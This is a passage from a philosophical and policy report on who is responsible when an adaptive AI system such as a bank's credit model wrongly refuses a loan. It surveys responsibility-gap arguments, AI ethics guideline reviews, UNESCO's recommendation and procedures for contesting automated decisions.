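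Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that machines are not morally responsible for their actions, even if they choose them, because their designers have already settled the beliefs and desires on which they base the choice. This argument fits a system that follows fixed rules, but it fits an adaptive system less well because such a system learns some of its "beliefs" from data that its designers never saw.

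This dispute matters less than one might expect for deciding who is responsible for today's systems. Sullins himself says that most of the praise or blame for robots used in police work and war belongs to their owners and operators, because the decision to own and use them is the most important moral question. Even if a machine were a moral agent, other people could still be responsible for what it does, just as a manager can share the blame for what an employee does. In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) consider an agent that can learn, has intentionality and can modify the whole table that controls it. They argue that its designer would keep "strong moral responsibility" for it even if it met Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency.

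### When designer and user were both careful

Johnson's analysis identifies who took part in an action, but not how much responsibility each of them bears. Suppose the developer tests the credit model thoroughly, limits how far an update can shift anyone's score, and tells the bank in writing what remains uncertain. The bank reads the warning and checks a sample of refusals every week. Both companies have been careful, as Johnson advised. But the model then learns from a run of bad loans that people with several small employers repay less often, and it refuses the parcel driver, who would have repaid.

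Johnson's paper offers no way to decide whether releasing a system with unpredictable behaviour is careless in itself, whatever the precautions, or whether the risk was reasonable and nobody is to blame for the refusal. The first answer would condemn almost every system that learns in use, including those that make fewer mistakes than the people they replaced. If the second is right, Matthias seems to have found a real case of his responsibility gap, unless the refusal is just an accident, like the loss of the vehicle in the Martian sandstorm.

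"The user" can also be many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how public bodies have automated decisions about student loans, speeding tickets and tax returns. Responsibility for these decisions has moved from the officials who met the public to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into software. Something similar has happened at the bank. The employee who tells the parcel driver about the refusal uses the system by reading its output, but other people bought it and chose the score below which it refuses a loan.

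Users also apply technology in ways its designers did not foresee. If the developer built the model for credit cards and the bank applied it to van loans, the bank presumably bears more of the responsibility. Johnson's analysis makes that choice relevant but does not establish how much weight it has.

Johnson's account supports holding the companies answerable better than it supports blaming them. Even if both companies were careful, the refusal is part of something they did. So the parcel driver can ask the developer why it let the model learn in this way, and the bank why it relied on the result. Replying that the system learned the pattern by itself would not be enough, because the driver is asking about the companies' decisions.

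## Replies to the responsibility gap

If the bank and the developer were both careful, the parcel driver's refusal may leave a responsibility gap, depending on how the term is defined. Philosophers wrote about responsibility gaps for more than a decade before anyone set out the conditions for one.

### What would count as a gap

Johannes Himmelreich, writing about autonomous weapons in 2019, gave three conditions, which Da Silva quotes in *Responsibility Gaps* (2024). There is a gap if and only if:

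1. a merely minimal agent does something,
2. no one is responsible for it, and
3. a human being who had done it would have been responsible.

A minimal agent has something like beliefs and intentions and acts on them, but it cannot respond to moral reasons. Himmelreich holds that a responsibility gap arises only when such an agent acts, so that floods and landslides do not count.

Köhler, Roughley and Sauer define a responsibility gap as a case where it seems fitting to hold people to account for something to a certain degree, but either there is nobody it is fitting to hold to account, or those people deserve to be held to account to a lesser degree.

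The two definitions can give different results for the same loan refusal. A model that turns an applicant's record into a score hardly has beliefs or intentions. If it has none, Himmelreich's definition rules out a gap, even if nobody was to blame. If we count the model as a minimal agent, we have to imagine a loan officer in its place. She has noticed that recent borrowers with several small employers often failed to repay, and she refuses the parcel driver for that reason. She would certainly have to explain her decision, but whether she would also deserve blame depends partly on whether she should have phoned the driver's employers first.

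The mismatch definition doesn't require deciding whether the model is an agent. Suppose the developer skipped one small check and deserves a little blame, while the loss of the driver's livelihood seems to call for a lot. This mismatch counts as a gap, but Himmelreich would find none because someone is responsible. Da Silva prefers the mismatch view because in the standard cases some people usually are responsible for part of what happened. In 1987, for example, a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts did not penalise anyone as much as seemed appropriate.

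Much then depends on how far to trust the intuition that someone should be held to account. Da Silva requires the intuition to be robust, and probably justified, so wanting someone to blame for storm damage is not enough to show a gap. Himmelreich's comparison with a human being offers a way to test the intuition, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think it is the wrong comparison. They argue that a minimal agent is more like a young child than an adult, and that nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child does damage. That seems partly right, but when a toddler breaks something in a shop, people tend to expect the parents to answer for it.

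### Four gaps in place of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has run several problems together. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI can undermine:

| Gap | The responsibility at stake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | An automated driving system is involved in an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
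| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | A doctor who uses AI cannot explain the reasons for her diagnosis to the patient |
| Public accountability | Explaining official actions to a public forum | A government relies on a private company's system, which the public can hardly examine |
| Active responsibility | Working towards shared goals and preventing harm | Engineers or managers look only at the technical benefits of AI |

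Matthias's argument covers only the culpability gap. He argues that people can no longer predict or control what the system does, which are grounds for excusing them from blame. The doctor in the table may have full control over whether to follow the software's advice, but she still cannot explain that advice. Gaps in active responsibility can also arise when people have control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that their effects on people's privacy or political freedom are not her job. She could change the products if she saw a reason to.

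The public accountability gap concerns people who cannot get reasons for decisions that public bodies make about them. Suppose the parcel driver had applied to a welfare office instead of a bank. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in saying that an official is publicly accountable if he must explain and justify his conduct to a forum that can question him, judge him and perhaps impose consequences. But the office may have bought its system from a company that is not accountable to voters and keeps its methods secret. The engineers who turned the law into software work out of public view. The data may have passed through several agencies, so the driver doesn't know which one to ask about a mistake. Virginia Eubanks found private contractors in some US states who could not or would not say why their welfare systems had gone wrong.

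A responsibility gap can arise without a system that learns and, at least for blame, without a computer. Da Silva retells a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which a three-member committee decides whether to cut wages to pay for safety measures. The cut goes ahead only if a majority votes yes on each of three separate issues. If each member votes no on a different issue, every issue passes by two votes to one. Wages are then cut although all three members would have opposed the cut, and each can point to a voting record against it.

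Da Silva objects that the four gaps have different causes and need different remedies, so calling them all by one name invites confusion. A law that made agencies explain their software might greatly improve public accountability without narrowing the culpability gap. This is a good reason to distinguish the four, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also want to do. The gaps in explanation are probably more urgent for the person affected by a decision, and changes to the system widen them. If the welfare office's software has changed between the decision and the request for reasons, an official who looks up how it works may explain the wrong version.

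### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

The most common reply to Matthias is to trace the blame back to an earlier lapse, as we do with a drunk driver who should not have got into the car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such blame indirect and argue that a person can also be indirectly to blame for harm that someone else causes, as when somebody sabotages a car and its owner crashes it. They use the word "enablers" for those who make a machine or an organisation able to act, such as designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators. If a self-driving car injures someone because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are to blame. Their 2023 paper *The risks of autonomous machines* makes the general claim that either nobody is to blame for the harm or enablers are indirectly to blame.

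Tracing also answers the worry that companies could use autonomous machines to escape blame. Anyone who sets up a machine to do harm for that purpose is to blame for setting it up.

But tracing works only if there was an earlier fault to trace the harm to. The drunk driver was at fault for getting into the car, but a developer who tested the credit model thoroughly and limited what each update could change may have done nothing wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept this and say that some harms are simply accidents. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argued similarly about autonomous weapons. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise their argument, society accepts that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, if people took all reasonable precautions. It could also accept the failures of robots, if their makers kept the failure rate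 as low as technically feasible and reduced the risk to each person as well as the total risk.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the tracing reply comes close to begging the question. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but whether anyone can set such standards for AI is still disputed. Their objection shows that it may be very hard to tell a blameless failure from a careless one. It weakens the tracing reply but doesn't refute it, because it doesn't show that there are failures for which someone ought to take the blame and nobody deserves it.

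With an adaptive system, blame for a refusal depends on which human decision one traces it to. If the last one was the release two years ago, the developer can be blamed at most for allowing the model to change too freely, and perhaps it didn't. But release is seldom the last decision, because the bank chooses to keep the system running and its staff see the figures every week. If refusals of parcel drivers doubled in May and nobody looked into it, those who ignored the figures share the blame for the refusals in June. They can't be blamed in this way for the first few wrong refusals after a change, which happen before anything shows up in the figures. If the parcel driver was one of the first to be wrongly refused, perhaps nobody was at fault.

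### Answers in place of blame

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap even then. In Da Silva's account, he argues that responsibility takes several forms, and that an apparent gap in one may disappear once we pay attention to the others. On this view, those who see a gap have treated blame as the only form of responsibility. When nobody deserves blame for a refusal, people can still ask the bank for reasons, and the bank can give them.

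Da Silva points out that if there are several forms of responsibility, there may also be several kinds of gap. If someone can be answerable for a decision without being to blame for it, their answer doesn't supply the missing blame, and an explanation is not obviously a substitute for redress. The parcel driver could reasonably still want the loan after hearing the bank's reasons. Tigard's reply also requires someone who has reasons to give. After the model has changed itself, the bank can still explain why it uses such a model, but it may be unable to answer the driver's question about why the model now gives weight to the number of employers.

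In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener goes further and argues that the harms of AI leave too many responsible people rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, and he proposes a sufficient condition for it. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this strict answerability because it requires no fault.

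Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has been driving carefully runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame him, but he would be callous if he said the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents have a right to an answer, and the driver has to tell them what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in it. The argument rests on an idea of John Gardner's. Someone who had a reason to take their children to the beach today but didn't still has that reason, and so now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver had a duty to guard against hitting anyone. He fulfilled it and the child died anyway, so answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive and offers it as the best explanation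 of what the driver owes. Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement of his.

With AI, many people are in the lorry driver's position. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol has designed a car to speed up when the road is clear, but its software sometimes mistakes a short gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Both the software and the tyres were necessary for the crash. Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for all of it, and he would add testers, regulators and consultants if they contributed too. How much someone contributed may affect whom the victims should approach first, but not whether that person is answerable.

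In his view, nobody can call all these people to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility, so that others can hold that person answerable without injustice. The problem looks manageable in lending, because the applicant deals with one bank, which can ask the developer, and she has little use for an answer from everyone who tested the model.

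Critics may object that this still leaves out blame, which is what people miss when they complain of a gap. Kiener answers that an absence is a gap only if the missing thing is needed. No human being is responsible for the movements of the planets, and nobody calls that a gap. He asks what a society with a fair and workable practice of demanding answers would still need blame for. Gogoshin, in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024), raises the related question of what good blame and praise do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that blame gives people an incentive to be careful, helps victims get compensation, and gives resentment a legitimate target. The incentive is a strong reason to blame careless people, and Kiener keeps blame for cases where an inquiry finds fault. But the only people left in a supposed gap took every reasonable care, so the incentive is a poor reason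 to blame them. Kiener has less to offer on compensation, but liability can cover that without blame.

Strict answerability works well for a system that has changed since anyone last made a decision about it. It requires neither foresight nor control over the outcome, so the bank remains answerable even if it shows that the model learned the pattern last month. It also distinguishes sensibly between contributors. The borrowers whose repayments taught the model had no duty to protect other applicants from wrongful refusals, so they owe the parcel driver nothing. The developer's position is less clear if it delivered the model years ago and no longer maintains it, because Kiener ties people's specific obligations to their roles and doesn't say when a role ends.

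An answer may contain too little to help someone who wants to challenge a decision. Kiener stresses that answerability differs from explainability, and that if the facts are clear, the lorry driver may only need to say that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control. Grieving parents might want to hear exactly that, but the same words from a bank would not tell the parcel driver which fact about her to dispute.

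### From gaps in responsibility to gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go beyond tracing and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, yet no human can be blamed. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

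The argument is valid, but it relies on the principle that having a reason to do something implies being able to do it, which is open to doubt. A bankrupt man may seem to have a reason to repay his friend even though he can't. The argument also doesn't affect the mismatch definition, which requires only that blame seem fitting. People could repeatedly have that impression even if no theory of responsibility could support it. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, is more conciliatory. He calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and replaces it with two others, one for the difficulty of finding out who is to blame and one for misplaced control. The first fits the parcel driver's case well, because the bank and the developer each know only part of what happened.

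In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that the real problem is control gaps. An agent has a control gap if it has less control over its effects than the moral control it should have or, in the case of a machine that cannot be moral, should imitate. A drunk driver has a control gap because drink has made him worse at noticing and acting on reasons to be careful, but a sober driver who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes does not. They say the difference is that the drunk driver exposed others to an unacceptable risk. The acceptable level of risk, they add, may be lower for machines than for people, since we forgive some weaknesses as part of being human. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to prevent or close control gaps through better engineering, human control or limits on where machines may operate, such as keeping drones away from built-up areas.

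It is difficult to say which risks are acceptable without already knowing who is to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that if an accident is blameless, it falls within the range of acceptable risk. But to judge whether the bank is to blame for a wrongful refusal, we would want to know if it let the model run at an unacceptable risk. Without a separate standard, such as a maximum rate of wrongful refusals for any group of applicants, the reasoning is circular. And a duty to fix the model helps the next applicant more than it helps the one already refused.

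But the idea is a more useful guide for people who run adaptive systems than a search for the culprit. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention an organisation that has grown so fast that its management structure is out of date. It once had enough control over its actions and has lost it without anyone deciding that it should. Similarly, a credit model might meet every standard on the day of its release and treat gig workers badly six months later, so the duty to check it must continue after release. Because the duty is forward-looking, it applies even if nobody foresaw the particular change.

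### Gaps that might be welcome

All these replies assume that a responsibility gap would be bad. John Danaher disagrees. According to Da Silva, he is thinking of tragic choices, in which even the right decision does harm that seems to call for some response. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it, for example, the doctors could choose and bear the burden of having chosen, or they could tell themselves that no tragic choice exists. Danaher argues that it is sometimes better to delegate the choice to a machine, even though the machine can't be responsible for what it does and it would be wrong to hold anyone else responsible. Delegating spares people anguish that a machine cannot feel, and it may help get the right thing done.

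The obvious objection is that somebody still has to choose the rule. Before the program can pick a patient, the hospital must decide whether it should rank patients by expected years of life, order of arrival, or something else. Delegation moves the hard choice to a calmer moment, which may well be a good idea, but the people who made that choice can still explain and defend it. If the program then learns to weigh the patients differently, this defence weakens, because no one has thought about the rule it now applies. The doctors would still be spared the anguish of choosing, but the patients' families could no longer be sure that somebody had considered whether the rule was fair.

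Danaher's argument does little to help lenders. A bank that refuses a loan to a woman who would have repaid it has made a mistake, not sacrificed her to save someone else, and it loses the interest as well.

### A theorem about shares of responsibility

*The Accountability Horizon* takes the opposite side from these replies and presents a mathematical proof that, in some groups of people and AI programs, nobody can assign responsibility properly. It treats responsibility as something that people and programs hold in shares, and it lays down four axioms for any legitimate way of dividing it:

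- *Attributability:* only those who had a causal effect on an outcome can have a share in it.
- *Foreseeability Bound:* nobody's share can be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
- *Non-Vacuity:* for every type of outcome, somebody's share reaches a set minimum.
- *Completeness:* the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups that contain a loop, in which people and programs react to one another. Each program gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1, found by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest score in the loop. The paper argues that no member of the loop can foresee its joint results with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share of responsibility can exceed that figure either, so the shares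 of *n* members total at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires the shares to total 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

In one of the paper's examples, traders and compliance officers work with eight trading programs. The smallest loop has three members and the lowest autonomy score is 0.621, so each member can carry 0.379 of the responsibility and the three together 1.137, just over the 1 required. If the score rises to 0.7, the total falls to 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. If an employee corrected the refusals of the bank's credit model and the model learned from the corrections, the two would form a loop, and the score limit for a loop of two is 0.5. The paper concludes that above the limit, auditing and oversight help only if they make the programs less autonomous.

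The Foreseeability Bound and Completeness axioms conflict even without any AI. If a man drops a brick from a motorway bridge, knowing that it has a one in ten chance of hitting a car, and it hits one, Completeness gives him all the responsibility because he acted alone. The Foreseeability Bound allows him at most a tenth, though he is surely responsible for all of it. According to the paper, groups without loops are governable at any level of autonomy, which should include a man acting alone. But to show that legitimate arrangements exist below its limit, the paper assumes that the foresight of everyone involved adds up to at least 1, which is often false for ordinary risks.

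It is a mistake to treat the probability of a harm as an upper limit on responsibility for it. The man on the bridge knew the risk he was taking, which satisfies the epistemic condition. How likely the harm was may affect how reckless he was, but it doesn't leave nine tenths of the harm with no one responsible for it. If the axiom required only that people could have foreseen the risk, the proof would no longer be valid.

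Completeness is doubtful for a different reason. Kiener, following Michael Zimmerman, denies that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people are responsible. If two people are each fully responsible for a death, it makes no sense to require their shares to add up to 1. *The Accountability Horizon* cites joint and several liability in defence of the axiom, but under that rule a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, which is closer to Kiener's view. The paper also considers weakening Completeness so that only part of the responsibility must be assigned to someone. This raises the limit without removing it, and it still assumes that responsibility is divided into shares.

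Attributability is a reasonable condition, and Kiener's account has a similar one. But the proof applies it to an outcome that nobody outside the loop affects, so everyone outside gets no share of the responsibility. In the bank's loop, that would clear the developer who built the model and the manager who decided to let it learn from an employee's corrections, even though both plainly affected the result. They are also the first candidates for responsibility under the tracing reply.

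The paper also lets programs hold shares of responsibility. It describes a hospital where two programs and one physician form a loop, and calls the hospital governable because its lowest score is only 0.175. If all three can foresee the result equally well, the paper's method of division gives two thirds of the responsibility to the programs, which neither Matthias nor Johnson would accept. If only the physician could hold a share, her limit would be 0.825, and the hospital would fail the test as well.

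The paper checks the theorem on 3,000 random groups generated by computer. Responsibility was left over in every group above the limit and in none below it. This result was almost guaranteed, because the paper calculates the leftover from the same formula as the limit. The paper describes the experiments only as a test of internal consistency. Nobody has yet measured these scores in a real organisation.

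Non-Vacuity is harmless, and the contradiction doesn't depend on it. Attributability is acceptable if it covers the people who build and install a system. The other two axioms are too strong as they stand, so the theorem does not establish that autonomous programs leave responsibility gaps. It may still be useful to know where people and programs react to one another in a loop, because it is harder there to work out who contributed what.

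Even on its own terms, the theorem has little bearing on systems that change, because it assumes that the links between people and programs stay fixed for the period under study. Changing links are left to future research. An update could change a program's score by changing how often the program departs from what its supervisor would approve. A score the bank calculated in March would therefore be of very little use in assessing the model that refused the parcel driver in June.

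## What AI ethics guidelines say about responsibility and challenge

While philosophers argued about whether anyone can be responsible for what a learning machine does, companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing principles for ethical AI. Most of these documents are "soft law", guidance that is not legally binding. They show whom organisations were willing to name as responsible, and whether those organisations thought a person in the parcel driver's position should be able to object. They cannot settle whether there is a responsibility gap, because an organisation can declare that someone is always responsible without showing that anyone meets the conditions for responsibility.

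### How the 2019 review worked

Jobin and colleagues carried out a scoping review, a method for mapping a large and untidy literature. No database lists AI guidelines, so they searched in stages. They found 27 documents through four web pages that collect links to such guidelines, 28 more through Google searches for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and another 17 through the references in those documents. They added 12 newly released documents before they stopped on 23 April 2019, for a total of 84. They accepted only documents that came from an institution, concerned AI and expressed a moral preference for some course of action. They left out laws and academic papers.

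Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies issued 18. Twenty-one came from the United States and 13 from the United Kingdom. Twenty-four addressed only the issuer's own circle, such as a company's employees, and such documents don't necessarily promise anything to outsiders, such as a bank's applicants.

One researcher tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted the tags into categories and ended up with eleven principles. Five of these appear in more than half of the documents:

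| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas coded under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, equality, challenge, redress, remedy, reversibility |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
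| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

No principle appears in all 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues also found that documents sharing a principle often differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to put it into practice.

### Whom the guidelines hold responsible

The guidelines rarely define responsibility or accountability. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* (Diakopoulos and colleagues, 2016) is a partial exception. It states that accountability includes an obligation to report, explain or justify algorithmic decisions, which is close to answerability. But the review codes accountability and liability together, so a document that calls only for explanations counts the same as one that calls only for clear rules on who pays. The figure of 60 therefore doesn't show how many documents call for each.

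The guidelines also differ on who is responsible. Some name developers, some designers, and others "institutions" or "industry". In the loan case, who is responsible therefore depends on which guidelines the bank has adopted. If they name developers, it would be the company that delivered the model two years ago. "Institutions" could mean the bank, the developer or both, and "industry" doesn't identify anyone the parcel driver could write to.

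Some guidelines recommend deciding in advance who is responsible, for example in contracts. This could work well for a system that changes, because the bank and the developer could agree beforehand who handles complaints after an update. The driver would still need to find out what they had agreed, since she is not a party to the contract.

Jobin and colleagues also found disagreement about whether AI itself can be accountable. They cite one document, *The Ethics of Code* by the software company Sage, for the view that it should be, in a human-like manner. They cite six for the view that only humans are ultimately responsible, including the principles of robotics from a British research council and a list from the trade union federation UNI Global Union. The second view doesn't answer Matthias's argument, though, since he doesn't propose to blame machines either.

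### Where the demand for a challenge sits

Jobin and colleagues listed the ability to challenge decisions under fairness, not responsibility, and some of the guidelines do too. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) notes that the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* treat the ability to contest a decision as part of fairness. This is reasonable, since someone a bank wrongly turns down has a complaint about justice.

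Many of the 68 documents on justice and fairness are about bias, discrimination or equal access to AI, so not all 68 should be counted as supporting a right of appeal. The review cites six documents that call for a way to appeal or challenge decisions, seven that call for redress and two that call for remedy. One document appears twice, so the total is 14, which is a sixth of all the documents reviewed, compared with four fifths for the 68. These citations may be examples rather than a full count. The policy institute Chatham House also writes that many sets of AI governance principles have no provision for remedy.

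Separating challenge from responsibility can leave people with a right to appeal but nobody who has to answer them. Suppose the bank adopts a fairness principle that applicants may challenge decisions, and an accountability principle that developers are responsible for their systems. The parcel driver complains to the bank, which refers her to the developer because the developer is responsible. The developer has never seen her file and has no power to grant her a loan. Neither company has openly broken a principle, but she still has no van. For the appeal to be useful, someone must have a duty to hear it and account for the decision, and the authority to change it.

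The separation comes partly from how the review coded the documents. Three of the six documents cited for appeals also say who is responsible. A discussion paper from the Australian government and UNI Global Union's list say that humans always are, and a paper by the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, names designers. So some organisations wanted both responsibility and appeals, but the review doesn't record whether they connected the two, for instance by making the responsible party hear the appeal. Jobin and colleagues came closer to connecting them in their preprint, where they remarked that promoting transparency and justice seems to presuppose more responsibility from those who make and deploy AI. The published version says only that these themes appear to be intertwined with responsibility.

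### Systems that change after release

None of the ideas that the review lists under its eleven principles is about learning in use, retraining or updates, but a few are related. One document recommends monitoring the integrity of AI systems over time to build trust. Another, which the review discusses under sustainability, says that the insights AI produces should remain valid over time. Several recommend monitoring or audits to prevent harm. One says that predictable AI will promote people's freedom. If Matthias is right about how unpredictable learning in use makes a system, that would be a reason not to allow it.

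The review doesn't connect any of this with responsibility for a changed system or with challenging its decisions. The 84 documents may still address the subject, since the researchers were looking for ethical principles and could have filed a sentence about retraining under safety. But the review doesn't show whether any guideline would let an applicant refused by the March model have her case re-examined after the bank has installed the April model.

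### What the counts leave out

Jobin and colleagues warn that their results may over-represent English-language documents. They could read only English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and no African or South American country is represented in the sample except through international organisations. They conclude that richer countries are shaping the debate more than others.

Some of the 84 documents also come from the same organisations, so they are not 84 independent opinions. Three are reports by the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, and two are versions of the same document by the engineers' association IEEE.

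The counts only record whether a document mentions a principle, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in appeals. A company that writes "we value accountability" on its website adds as much to the total as one that pays staff to reconsider decisions. The review reports a suspicion that companies use such principles to avoid regulation. The number 60 is therefore good evidence that responsibility had become a standard topic by 2019, but it does very little to show that anyone had accepted responsibility for a particular decision.

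### Later reviews

Two of the three reviewers repeated the review a year later for a committee of the Council of Europe. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) covered 116 documents and found growing agreement on the same five principles, sharp disagreement about what to do in practice, and the same shortage of documents from the global South. The reviewers added an automated search that counted a theme as present if a document contained at least one matching keyword, which makes it even harder to infer commitment to a theme from its count. "Liability" was one of the codes for responsibility, so a company document that disclaimed all liability would presumably have counted as mentioning responsibility.

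*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covered 200 documents from 37 countries, more than double the original sample, and its data were released so that others could check the results. The larger sample did little to correct the geographical imbalance. Only one document came from Africa, and South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied less than 4.5% of the total. About 98% of the documents offered non-binding guidance.

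Their own definition of accountability covers both developers and deployers, whom this report calls operators. But they report that most documents take accountability to mean that developers are responsible for their projects, while some extend it to users or even to algorithms. The emphasis on developers is awkward for adaptive systems, because a guideline that covers only the developer leaves out the bank's decision to keep the credit model running.

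Corrêa and colleagues group the documents' demands under 17 principles, and none of their definitions mentions appeal, challenge or redress. They define justice in terms of non-discrimination and reducing bias. The demand for appeals probably hadn't disappeared. They based the definitions on the groups of words that recurred most often, so a demand found in only a minority of documents could easily be left out.

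An earlier version of the same review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), discusses a definition of transparency from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which calls for explaining AI decisions and ensuring people's right to know. The paper points out that this definition implies a duty to explain without specifying who has that duty.

Reviewers have since paid more attention to practice. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) summarises several earlier reviews, including Franzke's 2022 review of 70 guidelines, which found that they largely ignore how to apply principles to the use of technology. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares frameworks from the European Union, the United States, China and the IEEE. It uses a form on which the researcher rates how deeply a document treats each principle, from 1 to 5, and notes whether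 the document defines its principles and provides concrete ways to implement them. Such a form could distinguish a company that only states a principle from one that has an appeals office. However, the form lists accountability but not challenge among its principles, so the researcher would have to record a right of appeal under fairness or "other".

### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) connects responsibility and challenge more closely than the reviews do. All 193 member states adopted it in 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, although they apply it voluntarily.

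UNESCO asks states to ensure that people can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, at any stage of an AI system's life and "in cases of remedy". It tells states not to give AI systems legal personality. Responsibility falls on "AI actors" according to their role, but this term covers everyone from programmers and companies to end-users. The parcel driver can therefore know that somebody is responsible, but not whether it is the bank or the developer.

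States probably can't deliver all of this. They can make the bank liable or require it to answer for its refusals, but legislation can't make a careful developer blameworthy.

UNESCO's provision on challenge is more specific than anything in the reviews. UNESCO wants people to have access to the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms. They should also be able to make submissions to a designated staff member at the company or public body who can "review and correct the decision". This is human review, and its placement under transparency matters much less because the text specifies who has to hear the complaint. The bank might object that the provision doesn't apply because nobody has a right to a loan. The driver could then turn to a broader passage, which asks states to ensure that someone investigates and redresses harms caused through AI systems, including through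 procedures that companies provide.

UNESCO also takes some account of change. It counts maintenance and monitoring after release as part of a system's life cycle, and it suggests that states consider certifying AI systems, with regular monitoring and re-certification "if necessary". It doesn't specify there how large a change would require re-certification. The bank's model could presumably go through several small updates under one certificate, even if together they changed how it treats parcel drivers.

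The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, assumes that AI systems are constantly evolving. It calls for laws that require companies and government agencies to keep ongoing documentation and submit to audits. It also calls for a working way to contest and correct harmful decisions. The documentation could matter as much to the parcel driver as the appeal, since it could show which version of the model refused her.

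## How a challenge to an automated decision works

UNESCO wants people to be able to take a decision to a member of staff who can correct it, but a complaint can fail before or after it reaches that person. Suppose the parcel driver receives her refusal on 3 June. The credit model marked her down for having four employers. Two of them are the same courier company, which changed its name last year, so she has only three. She has worked for all three for six years without a break.

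### From the letter to the objection

An applicant turned down by a bank first has to know that a system made the decision, and only the bank can tell her. A letter with a branch manager's signature looks the same whether or not anyone read her file. If it says only that she did not meet the bank's criteria, she may assume a person considered her case and give up. The letter also has to state where she can complain and by when. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey of social media users by Sarah Myers West, in which 245 people had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how, or did not expect a reply.

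The bank then has to show her the data it used and give its reasons. The data may matter more than the reasons, because she knows that the two company names belong together and the bank doesn't. She can point this out only if she sees the list. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise does not assume that the information people need has to be about the model's internal logic. If a loan officer made the final decision after seeing the model's score, the driver also needs to know how he interpreted it.

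A bank can easily undermine this step by sending a leaflet on how it assesses credit. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) observe in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that decision makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that people could use against them. That is a good reason to set by law what applicants get to see, rather than leave it to the bank.

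Next, the driver has to say what is wrong. She could dispute a fact (the four employers) or the prediction that she won't repay. She could also point to something the model ignored, such as her six years of steady income, or argue that a lender shouldn't count employers at all. The bank decides which of these objections it will consider, and a complaints form with room only for factual corrections excludes the rest. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on government systems, gives the example of a disability benefit that the law grants for "medical necessity". Applicants need a right to present factors that the software leaves out, because the ones it includes should not be the only way to prove necessity.

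Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections to the decision maker's own principles, such as how much risk a bank accepts. They reason that most disputes are settled by negotiation without reaching court, and that it is easier to hold a bank to principles it already has. This is sensible advice for an individual seeking a loan, but it means that a bank can apply a bad rule correctly to everyone and never lose a challenge.

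### The reviewer and the standard of review

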